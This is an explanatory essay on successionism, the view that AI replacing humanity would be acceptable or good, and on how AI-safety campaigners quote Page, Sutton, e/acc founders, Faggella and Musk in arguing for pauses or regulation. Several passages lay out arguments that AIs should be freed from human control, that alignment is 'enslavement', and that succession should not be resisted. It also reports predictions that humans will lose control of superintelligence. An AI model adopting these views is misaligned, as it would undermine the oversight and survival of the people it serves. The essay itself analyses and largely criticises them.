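# How AI Safety Campaigners Use Technologists' Remarks About AI Replacing Humanity

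## What successionism is and why it entered the argument over AI regulation

Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for artificial intelligence (AI) to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, even if humans died out. Some technologists, philosophers and writers have defended it, or have said things that sound like it. Campaigners quote those remarks as evidence of what the people building AI want, and use them to argue that governments should pause AI development, ban superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks) or regulate the industry more tightly.

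The idea is older than the name. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote of a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he did not mean it as a warning. The AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced the word "successionism" in October 2024, in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He used it narrowly, to mean foreseeing that machines will cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting that outcome. People could accept it for several reasons. Some think of AIs as humanity's children and of extinction as an ordinary change of generations. Others dislike humanity, or care more about their own goals than about what happens to everyone else, as a tobacco company does. Someone can therefore be a successionist in Critch's sense without having a theory about machine minds.

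Later uses of the term dropped the time limit and added the theory. The successionists in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) believe that AI is our rightful heir and could become our moral superior, so restraining it is wrong.

### Four claims

Arguments about successionism tend to run four claims together:

1. AI will replace humans.
2. That would not be bad.
3. That would be good.
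4. People should help it happen.

The first is a forecast, which someone can make without wanting it to come true. Critch, for example, gives humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI, and co-founded a healthcare company partly to keep the economy serving humans. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a map of arguments about AI risk, presents the question of whether AI is humanity's protector or its successor as a dispute about both what will happen and what would be good. People usually combine the two in conversation as well, which is how a gloomy prediction gets mistaken for a wish.

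Most people who say it would not be bad for AI to replace humanity attach conditions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines two futures. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art, argue about politics and remember us fondly. In the other, a mindless machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. Alexander could accept something close to the first future, provided that the AIs were conscious, were distinct individuals with some curiosity about the world, and did not take over by force. Alexander also doubts that such AIs will appear by default.

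Derek Shiller's philosophy paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) is the clearest statement of the claims that replacement would be good and that we should bring it about. Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that we can leave out the ageing, cruelty and hopeless desires that evolution gave us. He then argues that if we can greatly improve the lives of future generations while sacrificing comparatively little ourselves, we should, even if our choice changes who those future people are. Most of us already accept the reverse, that it is wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate for people not yet born. Land, energy and materials are finite, and artificial creatures could use them to live better lives than humans do, so Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction.

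The paper is milder than that sentence. Shiller rules out force and suicide, imagines humanity dying out over generations alongside its artificial offspring, and leaves open whether humanity has a duty to do this. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that machines can be conscious, which Shiller says is too large a question to defend in the paper. And it works only if extinction does little harm to the living, which is hard to reconcile with how many of them want grandchildren.

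Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who thinks successionism is false and dangerous, describes a common error in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). A speaker defends the modest idea that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treats the form we are likely to get if nobody prevents it as though it were the desirable one. Critics can make a similar error when they interpret a remark about the distant future as a call for extinction.

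### Replacement, merging and job loss

In the strict sense, successionism is about independent machines replacing humans. A lot of similar-sounding talk is instead about transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Many transhumanists hope to merge with AI or to upload their minds (copy them onto computers). The Guardian's *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner. One guest paraphrased the host as saying that those present were the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could now upload themselves instead. This remark isn't successionist in the strict sense, because the host expects to be around afterwards.

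People who hold the two views mix socially. At drinks after a 2025 symposium in New York, Vox's reporter sat across from a biologist who was keen to merge a select group of humans with AI, and beside a researcher from a major AI company who said it was fine if humans did not survive at all. The researcher reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AIs because they have learned from human writing. The philosopher Émile P. Torres would put much of this under the wider heading of "pro-extinctionism", which covers any view that posthumans of some kind should replace the human species.

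Alexander thinks that merging would not stay distinct from replacement in practice, and points to chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone. Then the programs improved and the human stopped adding anything. If the same happens with minds, people who merge will keep up for a short time and then fall behind the machines like everyone else. This is only an analogy, but it explains why some people hear "merge" as a polite word for "replace".

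Job loss is even further from successionism. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "replacement doctrine" in which AI does people's work faster and more cheaply, while states, labour and capital carry on much as before and humans stay in the economy, if only as consumers. Campaigners do not always distinguish replacing workers from replacing humanity. On a campaign page called *Protect what's human*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, writes that technology companies are "explicitly building AI to replace humankind". Underneath, FLI explains that the companies want to sell employers an AI that can do their workers' jobs.

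Critch argues that automation could lead to human extinction. He divides the economy into industries that machines need, such as mining, manufacturing and freight, and industries that only humans need, such as healthcare, farming and entertainment. If enough of the machine industries are automated, they can sustain themselves without humans as producers or customers. Pollution, depleted resources or war could then wipe humans out. That may be right, but the connection has to be argued for, because a company that sells software to do accounting has not taken a position on whether accountants should exist.

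### How the belief leads to opposing a pause

Suppose someone thinks that AI would be a worthy heir. Why would that person mind a pause? The reasoning goes roughly like this:

- Advanced AIs will have minds that matter morally, and it makes no difference that they run on silicon.
- A future that belongs to them is therefore not a wasted one. To insist on a human future anyway is speciesism: giving a being's interests more or less weight merely because of its species.
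- So delaying AI postpones something valuable, and keeping AIs under permanent human control wrongs them.

The economist Robin Hanson made a version of this case in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), a few months after FLI's open letter asked for a six-month halt to the largest training runs. Hanson counts as "genes" whatever shapes our descendants' behaviour, which is now mostly culture. On this view, AIs are our descendants because they are absorbing our culture (humour, law, friendship, music), and natural selection does not favour fighting your own descendants. Hanson compares a ban on advanced AI to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case the people in space come to outnumber those at home. Hanson also says that demanding fully aligned AIs, meaning AIs whose goals reliably match ours, amounts to demanding eternal enslavement or mind control. The appeal to evolution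 is the weak part of this argument, because what natural selection favours is a fact about biology, and people who want human grandchildren do not have to want what it favours.

Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, takes a different route in *A reflection on the posts I have written*. Barnett says outright that human extinction would be a devastating tragedy. But the usual case for delay counts far more than the eight billion people alive now. It counts every generation that would have followed, so that even a sliver less risk outweighs almost any cost. If AIs would carry civilisation on, Barnett argues, that enormous future is not lost. What remains on the scales is eight billion lives on one side and the cost of delay on the other, and Barnett thinks that setting medicine back by a decade could contribute to around a billion early deaths. Counting lives alone, a ten-year pause would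 then have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 12.5 percentage points to be worth it. (The billion looks too high. Some 60 million people die each year of all causes, so even a cure for everything, arriving ten years late, would cost more like 600 million lives, and the bar would drop to about 7.5 points.)

The weakest step in the argument is from believing that AIs could be worthy heirs to opposing a pause. A reader replying to Barnett pointed out that someone content for AIs to inherit the world should still want time to work out what makes a good heir, such as sociable instincts or an origin other than a war between rival AIs. Alexander reaches much the same conclusion. Barnett answers that nobody can guarantee the time would be used well, and that enforcing a pause would take large-scale surveillance and coercion. These are serious objections, but they are about state power,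 and someone who cares nothing for digital minds could raise them too. Belief in worthy heirs is a good reason not to ban advanced AI forever, but it is not enough on its own to justify opposing a temporary pause.

Most people who oppose AI regulation do so for reasons unrelated to successionism. They want economic growth, worry that China will pull ahead, or do not believe in the danger. Nobody seems to have counted how often each reason comes up, but these ordinary ones are common, even in the successionists' own writing. Hanson spends much of the Quillette essay arguing that AIs are neither able nor inclined to kill us any time soon, and regretting that past caution held back nuclear power and flying cars. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), which argues for a treaty, Aaron Scher describes a rival plan in which American companies race ahead to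 beat China, and people can support that plan without any view about digital minds. Anyone who holds the replacement doctrine, in which AI makes labour cheaper and causes no catastrophe, will also see little for a pause to prevent.

### The campaigners and what they ask for

Pause and safety advocates are groups and people who campaign to halt, ban or tightly regulate the most powerful AI because of its dangers. Their demands differ in strength. FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely. Scher, drawing on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research.

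PauseAI, a small volunteer movement with groups in more than 15 countries, wants a pause on advanced general-purpose AI under a binding treaty. Two of its organisers, da Rui and Fournes, write in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026) that it has run on less than $600,000 since 2023 and that its protest in London, which they call the largest on AI safety so far, drew 300 people.

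These groups care what AI builders want because it affects what might stop the builders. Da Rui and Fournes sort companies and governments into three kinds: those that don't know about the risk, those that know but feel trapped in a race, and those reckless enough to gamble everyone's lives on winning. Campaigners can inform the first kind and offer the second a treaty that also binds its rivals, but the third has to be bound against its will. A convinced successionist is an even harder case than the reckless, who would at least rather not lose, because warnings that AI might replace humanity won't move someone who wants that to happen. Better engineering wouldn't solve the problem either, since, as Critch notes, a perfectly obedient AI is no protection if the person it obeys doesn't mind human extinction.

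The remarks took years to reach the campaigns. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist and FLI co-founder Max Tegmark described an argument at a party in which Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement for the fastest possible technological progress, appeared in 2022, and in 2023 the computer scientist Richard Sutton gave a conference talk about AI succession. Business Insider ran stories on Page's remark and on e/acc, and in January 2024 Alexander presented the two together to a large readership. Critch supplied the name that October. In September 2025 the market researcher Dan Faggella held the New York symposium on building a "worthy successor" to humanity, which people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, according to Vox. A month later Kulveit collected lines from Moravec, Sutton, Faggella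 and the e/acc writers in one essay. By May 2026 Vox was explaining successionism to a general audience, and FLI was publicly campaigning for people to join "Team Human".

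## What Page, Sutton, e/acc writers and Musk said, and how well it is documented

Campaigners draw on a small number of remarks, and some are much better documented than others. Sutton made his on video and in print, under his own name. Musk and the e/acc writers posted theirs online. Page's remark, the most famous, is known only from other people's accounts, most often from Musk, who owns an AI company that competes with Google.

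### Larry Page and "speciesist"

In every version of the story, Page, who then ran Google, argued about AI with Musk, then his friend, at a party in California. Musk feared that machines would destroy humanity, but Page did not and called him a speciesist. The versions differ over the year and, more importantly, over what Page thought about humans dying out.

Tegmark witnessed the argument, and in *Life 3.0* he places it at a party that Musk and his wife threw in Napa Valley in July 2015. It ran past midnight and drew a growing crowd. By Tegmark's account, Page thought digital life was the next step in cosmic evolution, and a desirable one, and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Page also thought life could only spread through the galaxy in digital form. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay this future or lead to the military taking over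 the technology. At times he accused Musk of speciesism, of looking down on some forms of life because they ran on silicon instead of carbon.

In this version Page never says that human extinction would be acceptable. He expects a good outcome, and Musk keeps asking how he can be so confident. Page's optimism about AI, even if excessive, does not show that he is indifferent to what happens if he is wrong.

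Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography, *Elon Musk*, places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2013, with the investors Reid Hoffman and Luke Nosek among the guests. Page is less concerned about humanity in this account. He asks why it would matter if machines one day surpassed humans in intelligence, or even consciousness, since that would just be the next stage of evolution. Musk replies that human consciousness is precious, Page calls him a "specist", and Musk says that yes, he is pro-human. Isaacson spent two years following Musk, so his account is probably close to Musk's own recollection.

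Later reports mixed the two accounts. Astral Codex Ten quotes a Business Insider story that places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015, which fits Tegmark's date, but includes Musk's "pro-human" reply from Isaacson's scene. The evidence for 2015 is better, because Tegmark saw the argument and published his account two years later. Isaacson may have the year wrong, or Musk and Page may have had the same argument at two parties, which is plausible because they were friends who disagreed about AI for years.

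In April 2026 Musk told the story under oath, at the trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he dated the exchange to a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that Musk also testified that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be "fine so long as artificial intelligence survives".

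If Page said that, he is a successionist by any definition, but Musk is the only source for the remark. Tegmark's account doesn't include it, and Musk gave a milder version in April 2023, when he told the television host Tucker Carlson that Page had used the word "speciesist" after Musk asked about making sure humanity would be all right. Musk gave the stronger version eleven years after the late-night argument, and memories don't usually become more exact over time.

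Musk also had reasons to tell the story this way. He was seeking more than $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that he had founded OpenAI as a charity to protect humanity from people like Page. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports him saying that he wanted an open-source non-profit, the opposite of Google. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle. Musk's own AI company, xAI, competes with both Google and OpenAI, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) notes that he acknowledged on the stand that it is for-profit. He and Page had also fallen out. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after he hired the researcher Ilya Sutskever for OpenAI.

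Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist, but this seems doubtful given the timing. Emails disclosed in the litigation show Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, proposing an AI lab to Musk in May and June 2015. If the insult came in July, it may have strengthened Musk's resolve, but it did not start the project. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, calls Musk an "unreliable narrator" in general. Still, testimony under oath is stronger evidence than a podcast anecdote, and a second witness supports Musk's account that Page used the word "speciesist".

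Tegmark, the second witness, is not neutral either. Musk had given $10 million to Tegmark's organisation, FLI, a few months before the party. But Tegmark writes warmly about Page, and he published the story years before anyone used it in a campaign.

Page does not seem to have publicly confirmed or denied the exchange, so we don't have his account of it. We can infer little from his silence, since he has given hardly any interviews in the past decade.

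Some of the words attributed to Page were written by other people. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* puts quotation marks around the sentence about digital life being a "natural and desirable next step" and introduces it as something Page has argued, but the sentence is Tegmark's summary, written from memory. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes the phrase "sentimental nonsense", which is Isaacson's description of what Page thought of Musk's plea for human consciousness. In a Swedish translation on Marxistarkiv, the footnote for these quotations cites the 6 September 2023 issue of *Time*, which ran an extract from Isaacson's book. Neither quotation is invented, but a reader would think that someone had written down Page's words when he said them.

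Page very probably used the word "speciesist", and he probably thought a digital future would be good. Musk is our only source on whether Page would accept human extinction.

### Richard Sutton on succession

Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. His remarks, by contrast, are well documented, because he has said much the same thing in public for over ten years. But he combines a forecast with advice, and people quote the two as if they were a single claim.

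The earliest remark that campaigners use comes from a 2015 talk by Sutton. Jacobin reports that he asked the audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills us all, and then asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". The question is about a hypothetical disaster, but it suggests that he thinks even the worst case would not be so bad.

In July 2023 Sutton gave a talk titled *AI Succession*, recorded for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Two lines from it are widely quoted, that AIs "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The first is a hedged forecast. Sutton seems to have taken its wording from Moravec, who wrote in his 1998 book *Robot* that intelligent machines could displace us from existence and that this did not alarm him much, because he thought of them as our offspring.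 The second line is Sutton's own advice.

Jacobin's reporter then asked Sutton what he meant. He said that biological extinction was "not the point" and that the light of humanity, our understanding and consciousness, "can go on without meat humans". This is his most useful remark as evidence, because he was explaining himself to a journalist who had raised extinction, and he stood by his view. He treats the survival of the species as much less important than the survival of what it knows. In a line from the same period, quoted by Turing Post, he expects enhanced humans to succeed us first and AIs after them, and says this "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

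A longer session at the University of Toronto in 2023 shows that the succession Sutton had in mind involved coexistence, which is hard to guess from "we should not resist succession". Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton compared advanced AIs to fellow citizens. He argued that people with different goals manage to live together, so AIs could choose their own goals without causing conflict, and that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be wrong. He did not propose this freedom for every system, and said self-driving cars would remain tools. When the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas said there were virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, Sutton agreed that the aim was to avoid dominance. Agüera y Arcas's claim is hard to reconcile with the number of species that humans have wiped out.

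The fullest statement is the 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutton argues that succession is inevitable, in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and there is no agreement on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

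Patel accepts all four steps. The first matters more than it seems to, because the argument relies on it to rule out stopping. Countries have limited nuclear testing and banned ozone-destroying chemicals without agreeing on how to run the world. To stop, they would need to agree only on that, for a long time. This may be very hard, but Sutton's argument does not show that it is impossible.

His conclusion is also broader than most people who quote it suggest. He says that succession will be to "digital intelligence or augmented humans", so a future run by people with brain implants would fit his forecast. He adds that some possible successions would be good and others bad.

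He then gives advice, mostly about attitude, and encourages people to "think positively". He describes the change as a great transition of the universe, from things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to things that are designed, and says we should be proud of starting it. He says we can choose whether to see AIs as our offspring or as something to be horrified by. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him readier for change, and he warns against feeling entitled to a good future because we were here first.

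Patel objects that a future generation of Nazis would be human too, and nobody would hand power to them just because of kinship. He adds that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that people in Russia would have been right to ask which kind they were being offered. He suggests that we should at least teach AIs something like integrity, as parents do with children. Sutton doubts that there are universal values to teach, but he ends by adding his own condition that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he calls a very important point.

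Sutton's point about consent is important, but it fits badly with the rest of his argument. If succession is inevitable, it's unclear what people would be consenting to or what would happen if most of them refused, and Sutton doesn't address either question. A campaigner could fairly reply that voluntary succession to AI would require the sort of public decision that Sutton resists elsewhere.

Sutton told a conference in Shanghai in September 2025 that certain organisations and people stoke the fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). Five months later, in *The future of AI* (2026), the written summary of a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, he said that we should avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and seek decentralised cooperation. He added that if AI is the inevitable next big step in the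 development of the universe, we should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Sutton wrote that summary himself and had time to choose his words, so it is better evidence of his considered view than any line clipped from a video. In it, he supports the claims that AI will replace humans and that this would be good. He also connects them to policy, which Page did not do in his remark. Sutton does not ask anyone to speed up succession, although his own work is building AI.

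Moravec did make all four claims. Truthdig quotes a sentence from a 1989 article in which he "cheerfully concludes" that humanity has no more than about a hundred years left, and then offers ideas for speeding up its exit. But the article is nearly forty years old, and Moravec runs no AI company.

### The e/acc posts and their later denials

The founders of e/acc wrote under pseudonyms. The best known called himself Beff Jezos, and *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

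The e/acc writers' harshest line, "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure," appeared on an e/acc website and reached a wider audience through Business Insider. In the sentence before it, the writers profess faith in a process of adaptation that they want to speed up until it reaches a "technocapital singularity", roughly the point at which technology and markets improve themselves faster than anyone can follow.

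*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon and a co-writer posted in July 2022, gives the reasoning. The authors start from thermodynamics. In their view the universe favours arrangements of matter that are good at finding and using energy, living things are good at it, and intelligent civilisations are better still. They therefore want civilisation to grow and get smarter. Nothing in this depends on what the intelligence is made of, and they say that e/acc has no particular allegiance to the biological kind. Some of them, Verdon included, call themselves post-humanists, because they think that consciousness will have to move into non-biological matter to reach the stars. (The physics doesn't deliver the ethics here, any more than natural selection did for Hanson.)

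Verdon soon reaffirmed this. Truthdig reports that in December 2022 someone asked him on Twitter whether the consciousness that e/acc wanted to preserve had to be human. "Yes. Correct," he replied, confirming that it did not, and added that he was personally working on moving the light of consciousness into inorganic matter. On a podcast in 2023 he said that caring about "team human" was an in-group preference like caring about one's family or nation, and that it was "not clear to me why humans are the final form of living beings". He said this while arguing that some other form of life will settle other planets because humans are poorly adapted to them, a view that many people who like humans would share.

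Other people associated with e/acc have rejected replacement outright. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, posted in 2023 that e/acc "is not 'replace humans with robots'" and that more technology means more humans as well as more AIs. The investor Marc Andreessen has called the machinery of technology and capital pro-human. One issue of the e/acc newsletter rejects getting rid of humans because "we love humans", but another says that e/acc isn't human-centric and that consciousness is good as long as it flourishes.

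Truthdig suspects that the friendly statements are marketing. They could be, but the people making them may simply not share the views in e/acc's founding texts. Anyone can put "e/acc" in a social media profile, and Tan and Andreessen didn't write the 2022 posts. Those posts are good evidence that in 2022 Verdon and a few co-writers thought it would not be bad if something other than humans carried civilisation on, but poor evidence of what an investor means by adopting the label.

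### Dan Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella's position is easier to establish because he has written essays defining his term. He describes a worthy successor as an AI "so capable and morally valuable" that you would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide the future of life. He sets two main conditions. The AI must be conscious, with an inner life at least as rich as ours, so intelligence alone is not enough. It must also keep developing new abilities and new kinds of value, as life on Earth has done, which rules out an AI that fills the galaxy with copies of a single pleasant experience.

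Faggella thinks that replacement by such a being would be good, and that people should work towards it. *Wired* reported in June 2025 on a gathering he held in San Francisco, where the focus, according to the invitation, was a "posthuman transition" and not AI that serves forever as humanity's tool. But he does not think that companies racing each other are likely to produce a worthy successor, and he has called for international coordination to stop the race. On what governments should do over the next few years, he is closer to the people who quote him as a warning than to the accelerationists, although someone who hears only the phrase "worthy successor" will take him for an accelerationist ally.

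### Elon Musk, from hope to "success condition"

Musk, the main source for the claims about Page, has since said somewhat similar things himself. He has applied the word "bootloader" to humanity. A bootloader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and then has nothing more to do. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* traces Musk's use of the word.

On 3 August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter: "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable, so he was forecasting an outcome he disliked.

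On 2 April 2025 he posted an update, saying that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". The update no longer expresses hope, and it drops the words "just" and "unfortunately". Ginevra Davis, who wrote the Arena essay, thinks Musk had given up on keeping the future human, and she also hears some awe in the line. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* goes further and says he all but declared that the point of humanity is to produce the AI that supplants it. The change in wording is weak evidence for that. Musk had already used "bootloader" matter-of-factly years before, in an undated remark that organism.earth collects, where he calls us "the biological bootloader for AI, effectively" and says that merging with AI would be the best case. In the 2025 post itself, he makes a prediction without stating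 how he feels about it.

In his post of 5 October 2026, Musk called the spread of superintelligence a "great success condition". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported the same day that he had recast his old warning, so that humanity's success could include spreading superintelligence beyond Earth.

The metaphor supports reading this as successionism. Engineers use a success condition to decide whether a mission has succeeded. If the mission is to launch superintelligence, a bootloader that launches it has succeeded, regardless of what happens to the bootloader afterwards. The phrase doesn't require any humans to be around to enjoy the result.

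On a milder reading, Musk was naming one good thing that could come of humanity, alongside others he has wanted for longer. He has often said that he expects humans to continue to exist when machines do nearly all the thinking. Nordot reports that in 2024 he told an audience at the Milken Institute that almost all intelligence would be digital, while biological intelligence could serve as a "backstop". Gizmodo quotes him predicting that an AI which thought far enough ahead would care about "increasing the birth rate and extending humanity to the stars". People who look forward to human extinction would not usually worry about the birth rate. IBTimes UK also reports that he still stresses the risks of AI.

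Musk does not seem to have explained the post directly. The closest he comes is in a podcast interview with Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October 2026, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) published in an edited Chinese translation. He doesn't mention the post there, but he does discuss the subject. He says the threat to human survival is still real, but that no one person can stop the global race, so he would rather take part and try to steer it than watch. He wants leading AI companies to give their rivals a week to test each new model before release. He expects humans to lose the ability to give orders to a system thousands or millions of times more capable than they are, but he doubts it would bother to rule us. He thinks it would probably treat us as we treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, leaving us alone to live our lives.

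He is more hopeful about an AI built to seek the truth and be curious about the universe. He argues that it would find human civilisation valuable to study, and that a human society spreading to other planets would interest it more than a dead universe would.

This favours the milder reading. Musk expects AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence, hopes that humans survive, and is relying on the AI's curiosity to keep them alive. That hope is weak, because chimpanzees are endangered and a curious observer might be content with a small sample of us. People who want to ban superintelligence could make a stronger case by quoting the interview instead of the post, because in the interview one of the most powerful people in the industry unambiguously predicts that we will lose control of what he is building.

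The interview also puts Musk closer to Page than his testimony suggested. In court in April, Musk said he wanted a future like *Star Trek* and not *The Terminator*, and described his brain-implant company Neuralink as working towards "AI-human symbiosis". Well before the 2026 remarks, Truthdig argued that Musk and Page agree that something should replace us and disagree only about what. This overstates their agreement, because it counts any merging with machines as replacement. But anyone who quotes Musk against successionists will have to address what he has said since.

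### How far each remark can be trusted

In this table, confidence means how sure a reader can be that the speaker expressed the claim in the third column. Confidence can be low even when nobody doubts the wording.

| Speaker and remark | Source type | Claim supported | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page: Musk is a "speciesist" | Reported by Tegmark, who was present, and by Musk under oath | None of the four directly; it treats favouring humans as a prejudice | High |
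| Page: digital life is a desirable next step | Reported; Tegmark's paraphrase | Replacement would be good | Medium, since Tegmark does not mention humans dying out |
| Page: extinction would be "fine" if AI survives | Reported by Musk alone | Replacement would not be bad | Low |
| Sutton: succession is inevitable | First-hand, recorded | AI, or augmented humans, will replace us | High |
| Sutton: don't resist succession, embrace it | First-hand, recorded and written | Replacement would be good | High, with the condition that change be voluntary |
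| Verdon and co-writers: no allegiance to biological life | First-hand posts, at first pseudonymous | Replacement would not be bad | High for the writers in 2022, low for e/acc supporters in general |
| Faggella: we should build a worthy successor | First-hand essays | Replacement would be good, and people should help | High, but only for an AI that meets his conditions |
| Musk: humanity is a bootloader (2014, 2025) | First-hand posts | AI will replace humans as the leading intelligence | High |
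| Musk: "great success condition" (2026) | First-hand post | Replacement would be good | Low to medium; the later interview points to humans surviving |

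## The case for quoting successionists in the argument for regulation

Campaigners who quote Page or Sutton need further premises to get from "this person would accept AI replacing us" to "governments should intervene". They can supply those premises in at least four ways. Some of the resulting arguments need much better evidence than others, so a remark that is too uncertain for one can be good enough for another.

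### Motive: they can't be trusted to prevent it

Many people's first reaction to a successionist remark is that the speaker shouldn't be in charge. Written out, the argument goes:

1. The people who run AI companies decide how much to spend on keeping AI under control, and whether to stop if it looks dangerous.
2. Some of them would not see it as a disaster if AI replaced humanity.
3. People work less hard to prevent things that they don't see as disasters, especially when prevention costs them money.
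4. So someone else should have the power to stop them.

The argument doesn't depend on anyone plotting against humanity. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its cases, and nobody has to prove that the judge would have cheated. An executive who thinks it would be fine for AI to replace humanity may be very careful, but the rest of us can't check, and we have a lot to lose.

The arithmetic on a ten-year pause by Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize, is good evidence that the belief changes how much caution people will accept, even if they regard human extinction as a tragedy, as Barnett does.

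Campaigners can use a good quotation to show that a person holds the belief, but not that the person has any power over AI. This is a problem because the best-documented successionists tend to have the least power. Sutton is explicit and on video, but he doesn't run a leading AI company. Faggella is a market researcher. Page does have power, since he and his co-founder Sergey Brin have long held most of the votes at Google's parent company, but Musk is the only source for the worst remark attributed to him. Quotations also give little evidence of how the belief affects decisions, which depend on colleagues, investors and lawyers too.

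Musk's "success condition" post of October 2026 seemed to fill this gap, since he wrote it himself and has an AI company. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects some of the responses. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk hadn't just let the mask slip but had torn it off and burned it, and that his endgame was finally clear. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, shared Miller's post and called it "fucking terrifying" that the world's richest man was "ready to replace humans with machines". Marcus goes further than Musk's post, which named an outcome Musk would count as a success but didn't announce a plan. But both responses express the worry behind the motive argument.

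Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, used the post differently. Five days later he asked Musk, the investor Marc Andreessen and a third user whether they thought Musk was right. Ball wrote that Musk had claimed we are building a successor species and had suggested that AI models may have interests that matter morally. Andreessen is a prominent opponent of AI regulation, so he had to endorse the remark, disown it or stay quiet. Ball had his own reasons to press the point, since his employer competes with Musk's company and had faced Musk in court that spring.

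The criticism got far fewer views than Musk's post. When Torres copied the posts, Musk's had 5.6 million views, Ball's question had about 38,000, and Marcus's reply had about 31,000.

Musk was making the motive argument long before anyone used it against him. In an interview for *Tablet* magazine on 1 December 2026, which Huxiu published in Chinese, he again explained that he founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, so that an organisation at the centre of the field would care about humanity's future. He also says in the interview that humans may be only a bootloader for digital superintelligence, and that he is still on "team human". Musk thinks Page's beliefs justified creating a rival to Google, so he can hardly object when other people ask about his own.

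Some politicians make the argument without quoting anybody. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told the National Conservatism Conference that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". UnHerd (2025) reported that he accused leading AI companies of hiding a "transhumanist ideology" behind lofty rhetoric. In the extracts publicised in his office's *ICYMI* (2025), the only executive he cites is an unnamed one who predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Because that prediction is only about jobs, listeners have to take the ideology on trust. A quotation from someone who holds it would have helped him.

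### Rebuttal: somebody would build it on purpose

People who aren't worried about AI often say that nobody would deliberately build a machine to replace us. Campaigners can answer:

1. This is only reassuring if everyone who could build such a machine wants to avoid it.
2. Some capable people have said that they don't.
3. So we can't rely on self-interest alone to prevent it.

Campaigners can make most of this argument with quotations, because one clear exception, however unusual, refutes the claim that "nobody" holds a view. They don't need Page's remarks or an estimate of how many people agree with him, since Sutton's own written statements are enough.

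But people who say "nobody wants that" usually mean something narrower. On 5 November 2025 ControlAI, a group that campaigns for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, posted a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. Hinton expects countries to cooperate against an AI takeover "'cause nobody wants that", and his examples are the Chinese Communist Party and Donald Trump. He is talking about governments, so Sutton is not a counterexample.

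Five days later ControlAI posted what looks like the opposite claim. It reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, had said there were many signs of people wanting a superintelligence that would endanger or replace humanity. ControlAI posted about him twice more over the next two days. He thinks AIs that improve themselves, set their own goals or act with complete autonomy would be "very dangerous" and should never be built, and he says others in the field "just hope" such an AI wouldn't harm us.

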